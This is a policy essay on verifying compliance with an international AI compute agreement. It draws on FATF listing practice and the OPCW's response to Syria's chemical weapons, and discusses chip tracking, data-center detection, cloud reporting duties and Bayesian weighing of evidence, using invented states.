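An AI agreement would need a different rule for choosing which countries to review. A country with little money in its banks can do only limited damage to world finance. Hostland's banks may be tiny, but its two data centers were enough for a run above the threshold. If small or poor states were exempt from review, developers would know where to move to avoid it. Priority for review should probably depend on how many AI chips a country hosts, and poor countries could instead get a longer observation period and more trainers.

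### What would react to an AI list

An AI body could easily copy FATF's scores and plans, but it would lack the banks that put pressure on listed countries. Almost every economy needs foreign banks every day, so a listing starts to harm a country's economy at once. The nearest equivalents for AI are the companies that sell advanced chips, the cloud companies that operate data centers, and the investors and insurers behind them. Proposals to certify whole jurisdictions for AI depend on a group like these refusing to deal with jurisdictions that fail.

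These companies would need a reason to refuse, because a chip maker that ignores a warning about a customer gains a sale, whereas a bank that does so may pay a heavy fine. Governments would have to make the companies liable, for instance by linking export licences to the list. The US rule of November 2026 already requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to several countries that host data centers. The list would have force if it decided which hosts could get a licence quickly, but only as long as the governments of the main chip-making countries respected it.

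Chips also last for years. A listing would stop Hostland's data centers from expanding, but the 30,000 chips already there would keep working. Cloud operators might matter more than chip sellers because they can stop serving a customer within hours. They could also overreact, as banks sometimes do, and drop every client in a listed country, including its hospitals and universities. Northland owns its chips and its building, so it would need neither chip sellers nor cloud operators, and other countries would have to find something else it wanted from them.

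The timetable would also need to change. On FATF's normal schedule, at least two years pass between an evaluation and a black-listing, long enough for six 120-day runs in a row. But any FATF member can nominate a country on the basis of direct and specific knowledge, and a country that enters review this way gets no observation period. An AI agreement could use the same shortcut while a run was still under way, and ask the government to decide within days whether to order the data center to stop.

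## Sorting by conduct: missing laws and chemical attacks under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Unlike FATF's standards, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, covers a government's own hidden conduct as well as its control of private actors. It forbids its members to make, hold or use chemical weapons, and its Article VII requires them to pass laws that stop people and companies from doing so. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague oversees compliance through a yearly conference of all 193 members, a 41-member Executive Council and a secretariat that employs the inspectors. The OPCW has offered lawyers and training to members that lack these laws. It has suspended the voting rights of only one member, Syria, after investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin, a nerve agent, on a rebel-held town.

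### Members without the laws

In October 2003, more than six years after the treaty took effect, only about a third of members had legislation covering all the main areas. The Conference responded with the OPCW's *Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII Obligations* (2003), which assumed that many of these governments were having difficulties. States that needed help had until about March 2004 to tell the secretariat what kind, and states that could give help had until then to offer it. The secretariat would help draft laws and set up a *national authority*, the office in each country that deals with the OPCW. Each government chose its own dates for the intermediate steps, but all had to finish by November 2005. The Conference would then consider "any appropriate measures" to ensure compliance.

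That last phrase left room for pressure, but when the deadline arrived, the OPCW's *Follow-up to the Plan of Action* (2005) reaffirmed the duty to legislate, and no penalties followed. The Associated Press's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) notes that no member had ever lost its voting rights before Syria did in 2021. So for more than 15 years after the deadline, no government lost its voting rights for failing to pass the required laws.

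The secretariat now tracks progress against a list of "initial measures", the minimum for a state that has no chemical weapons and no chemical plants that it must declare. They include controls on dangerous chemicals, criminal penalties and a national authority. OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) describes the status as of the end of July 2025.

| Members whose legislation covers | 2013 | 2024 | 2025 |
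|---|---|---|---|
| All initial measures | 107 | 128 | 130 |
| Some initial measures | 35 | 36 | 36 |
| None, or none reported | 47 | 29 | 27 |

Almost a third of members, 63 in all, still lack full legislation. The number with full legislation has grown by about two a year since 2013, and at that rate the last of the 63 would pass theirs in the late 2050s. Setting up a national authority has been much easier than passing a law, and every member except Somalia now has one.

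Governments told the secretariat that they had too few people, kept losing staff and lacked technical expertise. Some national authorities didn't know which of their country's laws were relevant because ministries hadn't told them. A few governments reported less complete legislation than they had reported the year before, which the secretariat attributed partly to poor record-keeping. This evidence suggests incapacity, although most of it comes from the governments themselves.

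Only nine of the 27 members in the bottom row of the table answered the secretariat's request for an update, and the silence of the other 18 is hard to interpret. Replying takes almost no effort, so they may not care very much. But 25 of the 27 have at some point reported a draft law, and some members' drafts have been stuck for years. When free legal help is available and a bill still doesn't move, it probably lacks a minister who wants it passed. The secretariat seems to have noticed this. Besides reviewing draft laws and pairing experienced national authorities with weaker ones, it ran an "Influential Visitors Programme" for four decision-makers from one country, to persuade them that the law mattered and advise their delegation on how to argue for it at home.

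Nobody has suggested that these governments want chemical weapons, and the OPCW risks little by waiting for a country with hardly any chemical industry. Waiting is harder to defend when members have plants they must declare but haven't reported the additional laws those plants require. Hostland would be in that position under an AI agreement because it already has the data centers.

### Late destruction in the open

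The United States and Russia joined the treaty with by far the largest stockpiles, roughly 28,000 and 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents. They had until April 2007 to destroy these stocks, with a possible extension of five years. At the same October 2003 session that adopted the plan on national laws, the Conference let the United States postpone until December 2007 its interim target of destroying 45% of its stockpile. It also agreed in principle to move the final deadline, according to a US diplomatic cable reproduced in Scoop's *Cablegate*. Both countries also missed the extended deadline of April 2012. Russia finished in September 2017 and the United States in July 2023, more than 11 years late.

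Russia had been short of money in the 1990s, and other governments, including the United States, helped pay for its destruction plants. The United States had plenty of money and engineers, but people living near depots in Kentucky and Colorado objected to burning the weapons. Congress told the army to look at other methods, and the new plants took far longer than planned. A government that cared less about local opinion might have met the deadline, so the American delay was partly a choice.

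Other members tolerated the delays because they could see what was happening. Both governments had declared the weapons, asked for more time before the deadlines passed, and let inspectors watch the destruction. In 2011 the Conference decided that any state missing the final date should continue destroying its weapons, set a planned completion date and report its progress. Only Iran voted against the decision. The stockpiles kept shrinking, and a penalty was unlikely to have made the plants in Kentucky and Colorado work sooner.

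Openness about one stockpile doesn't prove that there is no other. In March 2018, less than six months after the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed everything it had declared, a former Russian spy and his daughter fell ill in Salisbury, England, from a Novichok nerve agent. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility. An AI compliance body could likewise be lenient with a major power that was late in registering its chips, provided inspectors could count the unregistered ones. But that count wouldn't show whether the country had more chips at an undeclared military site.

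### The procedure against Syria

Syria quickly gave up the chemical weapons it declared, but it hid the rest. If the OPCW had judged its members by whether they met their deadlines, Syria would have looked better than the United States. Syria joined the treaty in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, while the United States was threatening air strikes. Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog* puts the declared stockpile at about 1,300 tonnes. An international operation removed the chemicals in 2014, and other countries destroyed them.

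Three teams examined different parts of the Syrian case.

| Team | Question | Conclusion it had to reach |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration Assessment Team, from 2014 | Did Syria declare everything? | Whether the declaration was "accurate and complete" |
| Fact-Finding Mission, from 2014 | Did anyone use a toxic chemical as a weapon? | Use or likely use |
| Investigation and Identification Team, from 2018 | Who used it? | Reasonable grounds to believe |

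The declaration team compared Syria's list with samples, documents and interviews, and asked the government to explain whatever didn't match. It raised 26 issues, of which seven have been resolved, according to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The rest involve potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions. The burden was on Syria to explain the discrepancies, much as it was on Greece under the Kyoto Protocol, so the team could report that the declaration was incomplete without having to show that anyone had lied.

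The Fact-Finding Mission investigated alleged attacks but had no authority to name the attacker. Splitting the two tasks let governments that disagreed about blame accept that an attack had happened. A joint body of the OPCW and the UN identified attackers until November 2017, when its mandate ended after Russia vetoed an extension in the Security Council. In June 2018 the OPCW's members created the Investigation and Identification Team to identify attackers in incidents where the secretariat had found that chemical weapons were used or likely used and the joint body hadn't issued a report.

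The new team's first report, in April 2020, covered three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. As the human-rights advocate Fadel Abdulghany explains in *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights*, the team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin in two of the attacks and chlorine on the town's hospital in the third. "Reasonable grounds" is a standard well below the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a criminal court would need. The lower standard seems right because the most the body could do was take away a state's vote, not send anyone to prison.

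In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to do three things:

- declare the facilities where it had made and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah;
- declare all the chemical weapons it still had, and the places where it produced them;
- resolve every outstanding issue with its original declaration.

Syria did none of them. The treaty allows the Conference to suspend a member's rights when that member fails to meet such a request, so members didn't need to agree on Syria's motive before acting. The wait for an answer served much the same purpose as FATF's action plans, but it was shorter.

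A week before the Conference voted on suspending Syria's rights, Syria dismissed a further finding, about an attack in 2018, as "fabricated" (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*). The Conference suspended those rights on 21 April 2021 by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. Asharq Al-Awsat lists Russia, China and Iran among the opponents. The treaty requires two-thirds of the votes cast for or against, and 85% were in favour. Under FATF's consensus rule, Russia could have blocked the decision alone.

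Syria lost the right to vote, to stand for election to the Council and to hold office in the OPCW. It could still attend meetings and remained bound by the treaty, whereas expulsion would have freed it from its obligations. But the penalty was small for a government fighting a civil war with weapons it considered useful. Bashar al-Assad's government completed none of the three measures in the three and a half years before it fell. The threat of air strikes in 2013 had at least made it give up 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. No member ever asked for a *challenge inspection*, which the treaty provides for and which lets one party have a suspected site in another inspected.

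The procedure was also slow. Four years passed between the attacks on Ltamenah and the suspension, partly because members first had to create a team to determine who was responsible. An AI agreement could avoid that part of the delay by setting up both kinds of investigation in advance.

### Which facts showed intent

Most of what the declaration team found showed only that the declaration was incomplete. Syria had been at war since 2011, and in a war records burn, scientists leave and rebels capture depots, so even an honest government might have submitted an incomplete list. The secretariat has information that more than 100 undeclared sites may have been involved in the program, but this doesn't prove that officials left out each of them on purpose.

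Evidence of a chemical attack didn't automatically count against the government either. Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy* notes that Islamic State used sulphur mustard in the same war. Until someone had identified the attacker, the evidence could have meant that the state was using chemical weapons or that it had lost control of territory where others were using them.

The sarin at Ltamenah was much stronger evidence. If the air force dropped sarin in 2017, Syria had either kept some back in 2013 or made more since. Either would breach the state's own duty not to keep or make chemical weapons, and neither could happen without people in the armed forces knowing. The Council reasoned similarly when it treated the use of the weapons as proof that Syria's declaration was incomplete. The investigators linked the air force's actions to the leadership by inferring that an operation of such strategic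 importance would need orders from the highest levels of the armed forces. This inference is reasonable, though weaker evidence than a written order.

Towns use chlorine to clean their water, so possessing it proves nothing about a government's intentions. Only using it as a weapon breaks the treaty. AI chips are more like chlorine than sarin, so the number of chips in a building would rarely be enough to show what its owner intended.

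The 90-day deadline also helped to distinguish unwillingness from inability, at least for two of the three demands. A military that had bombed Ltamenah knew which facilities the bombs came from, and the government could have declared those facilities without foreign training or money. Resolving every old discrepancy was much harder, so failing only at that would have been weak evidence of defection.

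Syria's treatment of the inspectors also suggested deliberate defection. From 2021 it refused a visa to the declaration team's lead technical expert, which incapacity does not explain. In the same year it reported that an air strike had destroyed two chlorine cylinders connected with a deadly 2018 attack on the town of Douma. The secretariat had told Syria not to move the cylinders, and its inspectors had last seen them at a site about 60 kilometers away. Incapacity could explain losing evidence in an air strike, but someone in Syria had chosen to move the cylinders beforehand.

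The most direct physical evidence came in May 2026, when inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, some matching the types used in the attacks of 2013 and 2017 (Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*). It is hard to see how a military could forget weapons of a type it was still using, though it might forget a depot of obsolete shells.

### After Assad

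Rebels overthrew Assad on 8 December 2024. Syria's obligations didn't change with its government, so the new leaders inherited the false declaration and the suspension. They told the OPCW's director-general in February 2025 that they would cooperate fully, and inspectors were visiting sites by March.

In October 2025 the Executive Council set out its new assessment in OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025). It blamed the former regime for more than 11 years of "obstruction". It attributed the remaining problems to the old program's secrecy, gaps in the records, threats from armed groups, air strikes on suspected sites, and a shortage of experts, money and equipment. These causes cover most of the components of a state's ability to comply. The Council asked other members to provide equipment, training and funds. It also ended the compulsory twice-yearly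 inspections of two research sites and let the secretariat and Syria agree on emergency destruction plans without waiting for the Council's approval.

In May 2026 the secretariat reported that Syria's new government, like Assad's, hadn't completed any of the three measures demanded in 2020. A compliance body that looked only at completed measures would have seen no difference between the two governments. The governments differed in what they did with the means they had. The new government opened sites, arranged interviews with former weapons scientists and handed over 34 boxes of documents in January 2026. In June it amended the old declaration to add a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions.

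Some of its conduct was less reassuring. In January 2026 the secretariat's teams visited sites near Aleppo, one of which was missing 75 undeclared cylinders that the Syrians had reported. The army opened an investigation, and the government sent the OPCW its preliminary findings. Assad's officials had also reported the loss of their two cylinders, so reporting a loss is weak evidence of good faith. A credible account of who took the cylinders and the recovery of some of them would be better evidence, but an army investigating its own command may not be independent enough to produce either.

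Elsewhere the limits were clearly practical. The secretariat pulled its staff out of Syria in March because of threats to their safety, and its teams returned once conditions improved. It had worked with the Syrian authorities to list what they lacked, from protective equipment to people trained to keep a reliable record of who had handled each sample. Six months later the government still hadn't sent its written comments on the list, perhaps because of the same staff shortage. By May, pledges and contributions to the OPCW's fund for its Syrian missions had reached €64.3 million, and the secretariat estimated that it would need another €12.5 million for 2027.

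The 2021 decision that suspended Syria's rights provided for their return once Syria had completed all three measures. This condition was appropriate for a government that was withholding information, but a willing government that had to search for the same information might have waited years. In November 2025 the Conference therefore allowed the Council to restore the rights in view of "any progress made". The Council did so by consensus on 9 July 2026, on a proposal with 67 sponsors, while 19 of the 26 issues remained open. DW quotes the OPCW as citing a "significant change in circumstances".

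Politics surely helped, since the United States had announced a day earlier that it would take Syria off its list of state sponsors of terrorism, and Qatar had sponsored the proposal. But the Council also had evidence it had lacked under Assad, including the bombs and rockets. It gave up some leverage by acting before the work was complete, though Syria's duties and the inspections continue. The Council and the Conference each wrote that their decisions set no precedent, presumably to keep the next government under suspension from demanding the same treatment.

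Drafters of an AI agreement could avoid needing an exception by tying the return of rights to steps that a cooperative government can take at once, such as opening sites, handing over records and correcting the declaration. The risk is that Northland would replace a minister, announce a fresh start and ask for its rights back. Syria's change of will was unusually easy to believe because its new rulers had spent years fighting the old ones and then exposed weapons that their predecessors had hidden.

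In August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. This was a modest start, since the bombs were empty (Defence24). At the Conference in November, the OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, praised Syria's cooperation (Ibrahim 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). She also said that a team had identified more equipment earlier that month, probably for making or using chemical weapons. A Syrian minister told the same meeting that Damascus had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents, according to Asharq Al-Awsat.

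If Northland's government fell, its successors might be just as willing to cooperate and almost as poorly informed. They could open the military site and find the engineers and training logs gone. In 2025, inspectors in Syria found traces of a chemical warfare agent in barrels that had been decaying underground. A training run leaves no such residue, and a copy of the finished model could be on a few drives anywhere in the country.

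## Evidence that separates concealment from weak control of computing

Inspectors in Syria had chemical traces and bomb casings, but a compliance body investigating an undeclared training run might have only electricity bills, chip sales records, customer accounts and whatever employees are willing to tell it. It would have to establish whether a run broke the rule, who carried it out, and whether the government knew or could have known. It should probably answer these questions separately, as the OPCW did in Syria, because evidence that settles one may be useless for another. A power meter can show that Hostland's two data centers were busy for 120 days, but not who rented the chips or what the three officials knew.

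Most research on verifying AI agreements concerns whether a violation occurred, and much of it assumes that the state is trying to cheat. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect attempts to defeat monitoring to come from well-resourced governments. That assumption is sensible when designing a system that has to work against Northland, but a compliance body that kept it when explaining a breach would treat every gap in Hostland's records as deliberate concealment.

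### Finding hidden data centers

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the control of AI chips into three tasks: stopping violations in monitored data centers, making sure new chips go to monitored data centers, and finding unmonitored chips. Hostland's customer broke the rule inside two declared data centers, so a search for hidden buildings would not have helped. Such a search is meant to find sites like Northland's military site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the task most likely to become impossible as limits on training get stricter.

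Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures on known chips from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing. Its catalog of data centers covers sites housing about 3 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 15%. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a broader search would find more. Ownership is easier to establish than location, and Epoch traced 15.7 million chips to the company that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China, and the rest belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. Northland would need 30,000, or about 3% of those.

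Satellites can reliably detect data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts (MW), enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they may miss smaller ones. Large sites are recognizable by their cooling equipment. Chips drawing 10 MW fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters but may need an array of cooling towers, and only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have even one. The rooftop equipment of a 1 MW data center could be mistaken for that of a hospital or a supermarket.

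The 10 MW figure rests on a single open study. Its image classifier found every data center above that size and missed all four below it, a very small sample. Intelligence agencies may do better, but these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out undiscovered facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. Northland's facility, at around 30 MW, falls within that range.

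How serious this is depends on the compute threshold. Running at 40% of full speed, 10,000 H100-equivalents would take about 290 days to reach the invented agreement's limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. A search that finds most sites of that size therefore offers some protection, at least against a run at a single site. But Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would ban runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. At 10²⁴, a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would reach the limit in about a month, and satellite images would probably show nothing unusual.

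Koopmanschap and Barten cover only detection, which they list as a limitation. If inspectors found Northland's building, they would know where the chips were, but they would still have to find out what the chips had been used for, which agency was in charge and whether ministers had approved it.

### Checking chips and power use

Inspectors could start work without new technology if governments let them in. Scher and Thiergart describe teams that visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for secret buildings, partly because few companies make the chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest tracking random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed. Chips sold before the tracking began would be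 harder to trace.

Chip records can point to a possible user as well as a possible breach, as when a seller's invoices show that 30,000 chips went to a supplier of Northland's army and inspectors can't find them at any declared site. The supply of chips is also limited, so, as Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) note in *Verification for International AI Governance*, the more of a state's computing inspectors can account for, the smaller any hidden program can be. This works less well if the state can make chips in secret. The records also don't show why a chip is missing, since smuggling, a clerical error and diversion by a defense ministry would all leave the same gap in the register.

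Power data are harder to interpret. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could reliably use power consumption to tell training from other work if a government were trying to mislead them. Harack and colleagues say that classifying work from data on hardware use is very difficult even when nobody is hiding anything.

Baker and colleagues would instead have inspectors estimate the total computing a data center could have done, from its power use or the hours its chips ran, and check whether the declared jobs account for it. To catch cheats, inspectors would have to assume that the chips ran efficiently. An honest operator with inefficient software could then fail the test. Suppose inspectors assume that the chips reached 50% of full speed, which good developers commonly achieve in training, but Hostland's engineers managed only 30%. The declared jobs would account for 60% of the estimate,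 and the other 40% would look like a hidden run.

Baker and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest giving operators technical help to reach the assumed efficiency. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the declared jobs with the operator's own software. If the jobs run at 30% efficiency, poor engineering explains the gap. If they run at 50%, the operator would still have to account for some computing, though inspectors wouldn't know whether the government was involved.

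### Cloud customers and their providers

When a violation occurs on rented chips, the customer, the cloud provider or the host government could be to blame. Baker and colleagues propose using reporting duties to help identify who is responsible. A provider or host government should normally notice a violation before international inspectors do. If it reports the customer, suspicion falls on the customer, but if it stays silent despite a duty to report, it may be complicit.

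Silence is evidence of complicity only if the silent party could see the violation. In Hostland, the two data center operators each saw only half of the run, and the government had no legal power to compare their accounts. Under a simple reporting rule, both operators and the government would look complicit, although none of them knew about the run.

The providers could have known more about their customers, though. Cloud companies usually charge by the chip-hour, and 15,000 chips running for 120 days use 43 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the price Baker and colleagues use for an H100 in one of their estimates, that comes to about $86 million. A company that takes that much money from a recently registered firm with no products or staff has good reason to ask who is behind it, and is at least careless if it doesn't.

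Investigators could try to link both accounts to one customer by looking for a shared director, a shared payment source or rentals that began on the same day. If the customer trained a single model across both data centers, the data centers would have had to exchange updates throughout the run, and network records might show that traffic. This evidence would identify the customer and help prove the violation. It would reveal little about what the government knew, because officials may never have seen the two companies' private records.

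A reporting duty could still help establish what the government knew and when, because each report is dated. Suppose one of the data centers wrote to the ministry on day 25 about a suspicious customer. From that day the government knew enough to ask questions, whatever it had known before. If officials passed the letter on and requested the second data center's records, ignorance becomes the likelier explanation for the earlier inaction. If someone at the ministry told the provider to stop asking, concealment becomes more likely. The compliance body should therefore receive its own copy of each report, so that a complicit ministry can't suppress it.

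### What employees might know

Large training runs involve many people. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 (excluding Microsoft's staff), 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A hidden data center also needs builders, maintenance workers and suppliers. Any of these people might reveal a violation on purpose or contradict the official account in an interview.

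However, an engineer could describe the run, and an electrician the building, without knowing whether a minister had approved either. Baker and colleagues also list the officials who discuss, order or coordinate a violation. These officials could give the most direct evidence of deliberate defection, but they are few and probably the least willing to talk.

One proposal for protecting whistleblowers is to have all relevant employees regularly visit an office that the inspectors control, each for the same length of time, so that the employer can't tell who reported something. Baker and colleagues warn that this may still fail if a government uses a small group of loyal people. Rewards might also encourage false accusations, so they would be paid only after the allegation was independently confirmed. Harack and colleagues consider evidence from personnel too unreliable to support an agreement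 by itself, although such a program would be quick to set up.

Confused answers in an interview would be weak evidence of lying. Nobody took the confusion over Greece's emissions inventory for concealment. Hostland's three officials might well contradict one another about a run that none of them had understood. The evidence of lying would be stronger if all three gave the same detailed story and the providers' records showed it to be false.

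Spies could supply evidence that interviews don't, such as an intercepted order from a minister. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. But the agency offering the intercept may serve a rival of the accused state and may refuse to explain how it got the information. A compliance body could use such a report to decide where to look without treating it as proof.

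### Signs of weak control and of concealment

The table below compares the signs a compliance body should expect in each case. Signs marked "Inferred" are based on reasoning from the two invented states and from other treaties, not on research into AI verification.

| Sign | What incapacity predicts | What concealment predicts | Innocent explanation for a suspicious result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
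| Errors in declarations | Scattered, and some hurt the state | Nearly all favour the state | The register lags behind deliveries, so every count is low | Inferred |
| Ownership and power supply | Private owner and ordinary grid connection | State body or front company, with a separate power supply | More data centers now generate their own power | Ownership inferred; power supply from Koopmanschap and Barten |
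| State funding or guards | None, or a subsidy open to any company | Money from a ministry's budget, and soldiers at the gate | Governments fund and protect other important infrastructure | Inferred |
| Altered records | Records are missing, late or contradictory | Somebody changed complete records, often after an inquiry | A clerk corrected a mistake, or a company deceived its own government | False declarations from Baker and colleagues; timing inferred |
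| Access after a request | Slow, but inspectors get in | Refusal, or delay until the site has changed | Fear of exposing unrelated secrets | Baker and colleagues; Harack and colleagues |
| Reports from cloud providers | Nobody sends them or reads them | The ministry suppresses them, or a state-owned provider stays silent | Each provider saw only part of the run | Baker and colleagues; innocent explanation inferred |
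| Employees' accounts | Nobody in authority knew | Officials ordered the run or helped to hide it | The witness has a grudge or wants a reward | Baker and colleagues |
| Action on a specific tip | Easy steps follow quickly, harder ones need help | Nothing happens, or evidence disappears | The tip was vague, or a court had to approve the search | Inferred |
| Enforcement of similar rules | Weak in other fields too | Strict elsewhere, absent at this site | Other agencies are older and better funded | Inferred |

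The direction of errors can help distinguish concealment from weak control. Suppose inspectors count the chips at ten sites and each time find more than the state declared. If errors were equally likely in either direction, this would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. A growing industry can also produce this pattern, because a ministry that updates its register once a year will list too few chips everywhere. If late updates are the reason, the gaps should be largest where the most chips arrived recently, which inspectors can check against delivery dates. A register that was correct for every private company and short only for the army would be much harder to explain as an innocent mistake.

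A state may refuse access for reasons other than hiding a violation. Harack and colleagues give the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed UN weapons inspectors because he feared they would reveal details of his security apparatus that foreign powers could use to attack his regime. Baker and colleagues point out that in nuclear nonproliferation, a refusal to cooperate can support a presumption of a violation, and that an agreement could make refusal itself a breach. The second approach seems safer because the body could respond to the refusal without claiming to know what inspectors would have found.

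It could also offer a narrower visit, for example by inspectors from a neutral country who see only the room with the chips. A state with unrelated secrets should be willing to accept some version of this. Harack and colleagues advise governments not to put AI facilities next to sensitive military equipment, so that inspections don't risk exposing military secrets. If the agreement included such a rule, a government that had put its chips on an army base anyway would have less of an excuse. Refusing help can be ambiguous for the same reason, because trainers might also see unrelated secrets.

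A specific tip tests a government more directly than a general demand for better enforcement. Hostland can't search every cloud account in the country, but it can act on a message that contains two company names and two account numbers. A state that does nothing for a month after receiving such a message can't blame a lack of information, and it would need a good reason to blame a lack of staff. A tip also shows a guilty government which records to destroy, so before sending one, the body should secure whatever records it can get from chip sellers and foreign parent companies.

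The body can compare how Hostland enforces similar rules. If Hostland's tax office regularly uncovers the owners of shell companies, the government has people who could have traced the customer. It may not have thought to ask them, so the body should suggest it and watch how the government responds. If the tax office can't trace owners either, the failure over data centers looks like part of a general weakness.

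The compliance body should ask for evidence that an honest government can provide, such as invoices, meter readings and a visit to a named building. It would be unreasonable to demand proof that no hidden data center exists anywhere on a state's territory, because even an honest government couldn't supply it. Harack and colleagues observe that a state can show its laws and even its enforcement actions, but would have great difficulty showing that it was not secretly acting against them.

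### Reading the signs in Hostland and Northland

Most of the signs in Hostland suggest weak control. Both data centers are on the declared list, with the right number of chips. They have foreign owners, ordinary grid connections and no public funding. Suppose also that inspectors get in within a week, the providers' records are complete though no official has read them, and Hostland's banks are also bad at identifying their customers. When the body sends the two account numbers, the cabinet orders the data centers to suspend both accounts the next day. It would then be reasonable to conclude that Hostland hadn't known about the run and couldn't easily have found it.

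Suppose again that Hostland's president owns shares in one of the data centers. His shareholding is a bad sign, but almost everything else stays the same, because his officials really can't find the run. The difference would probably appear after the tip. The ministry might acknowledge it, ask for clarification twice and find that the relevant official was on leave. Each delay has an innocent explanation, and a very small ministry would have some delays anyway. But it would have much less excuse for failing to order the data centers to preserve their records.

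Northland poses the opposite problem. Before anyone discovers the site, most rows of the table are empty, and the few visible signs are good. Northland has excellent laws, its private laboratories file accurate declarations, and inspectors can visit any building on the list. The first hint might be the 30,000 chips that went to an army supplier and never reached a declared site.

If satellite images or a witness reveal undeclared chips on an army base, inspectors may find that the building has guards and its own power supply, that the army paid for it, and that the commander won't let them in. These facts are weaker evidence of concealment than they would be at a civilian site, because most army bases have guards, generators and rules against visitors. The army might have bought the chips for permitted work and failed to declare them out of habit.

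More useful evidence would be specific to the run and not explained by the site's military status alone. For example, Northland might have fined a private company last year for leaving a smaller building off its declaration. Somebody might have changed the base's procurement records two days after the body's first letter, or an engineer might say that her manager told her to describe the project as weather research.

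The cost can also indicate whether the leadership approved the project. At an assumed $25,000 each, 30,000 chips cost $750 million, which a civilian ministry could hardly spend without a minister's signature. The OPCW's investigators reasoned similarly about the sarin attacks in Syria. The inference is weaker when the defense budget is very large, because an agency might be able to start such a project alone. In that case, the body would need to write to the cabinet and see whether the run stopped.

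### Updating a probability

A compliance body could weigh each of these signs by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the sign is under deliberate defection than under incapacity. Suppose 60% of defecting states would refuse inspectors access to a suspected site, and 15% of incapable states would. A refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 4. If errors strongly in the state's favour would turn up in 45% of defecting states and 15% of incapable ones, such errors have a ratio of 3. These figures are invented, since no binding limit on training has yet produced any cases to count.

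Say that before looking at either sign, the body thinks there is a 0.2 probability that a breach was deliberate. The odds are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. If the two signs are independent, the body multiplies these odds by both ratios:

0.25 × 4 × 3 = 3.

Odds of 3 correspond to a probability of 3 ÷ (1 + 3), or 0.75. Two fairly ordinary signs have made an initially unlikely explanation the probable one. How sure the body should be before it acts is a separate question.

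Two signs are independent here if, within each group of states, defecting or incapable, seeing one sign doesn't make the other more likely. The signs at Northland's base may not be independent, because a secrecy law that keeps inspectors out of every army base may also keep the army's chips off the civilian register. Such a law would cause even an honest but disorganised state to refuse access and have errors in its favour.

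Suppose that 40% of incapable states that refuse access also have one-sided errors, instead of 15%, and that the figure for defecting states that refuse rises from 45% to 60%. Once the body has seen the refusal, the errors have a likelihood ratio of only 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5.

| How far the signs share a cause | Ratio for the refusal | Ratio for the errors, after the refusal | Odds | Probability of deliberate defection |
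|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Partly | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| Completely | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

If the secrecy law explains both signs completely, the errors add no evidence and the probability is 0.5. The body would learn more from a sign with a different cause, such as how the police acted on a tip about a private data center, than from more oddities at the same base. Similarly, if three governments accuse Northland on the basis of one agency's report, their accusations count as one piece of evidence.

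Evidence against defection has to count as well. If 60% of defecting states would refuse access, the other 40% would allow it, compared with 85% of incapable states. Allowing inspectors in has a likelihood ratio of about 0.47. For a state that opened its site but had errors in its favour, the odds of defection would be 0.25 × 0.47 × 3, or 0.35, a probability of 0.26. Counting only the errors would give a probability of 0.43. Investigators looking for a violation can easily make this mistake, because a smooth inspection doesn't seem like a finding.

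Another weakness of the calculation is that it allows only two explanations. If Hostland's president is complicit, the state is both unable and unwilling, and the body would have to treat that as a third possibility with its own predictions. For instance, the president might let inspectors into the building, knowing that they wouldn't have the customer's name.

The starting probability may cause the most argument. The same two independent signs would raise a starting probability of 0.05 to 0.39, and one of 0.5 to 0.92, so Northland's allies and rivals could accept every ratio and still disagree about what had happened. The starting probability should also depend on the kind of breach, because a missing customer-identification law is probably innocent more often than an undeclared run in a government building. Members could agree on a figure for each kind of breach when they set up the compliance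 body, before any of them knows which figure will apply to it.

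## Feigned incapacity and deliberate laxity

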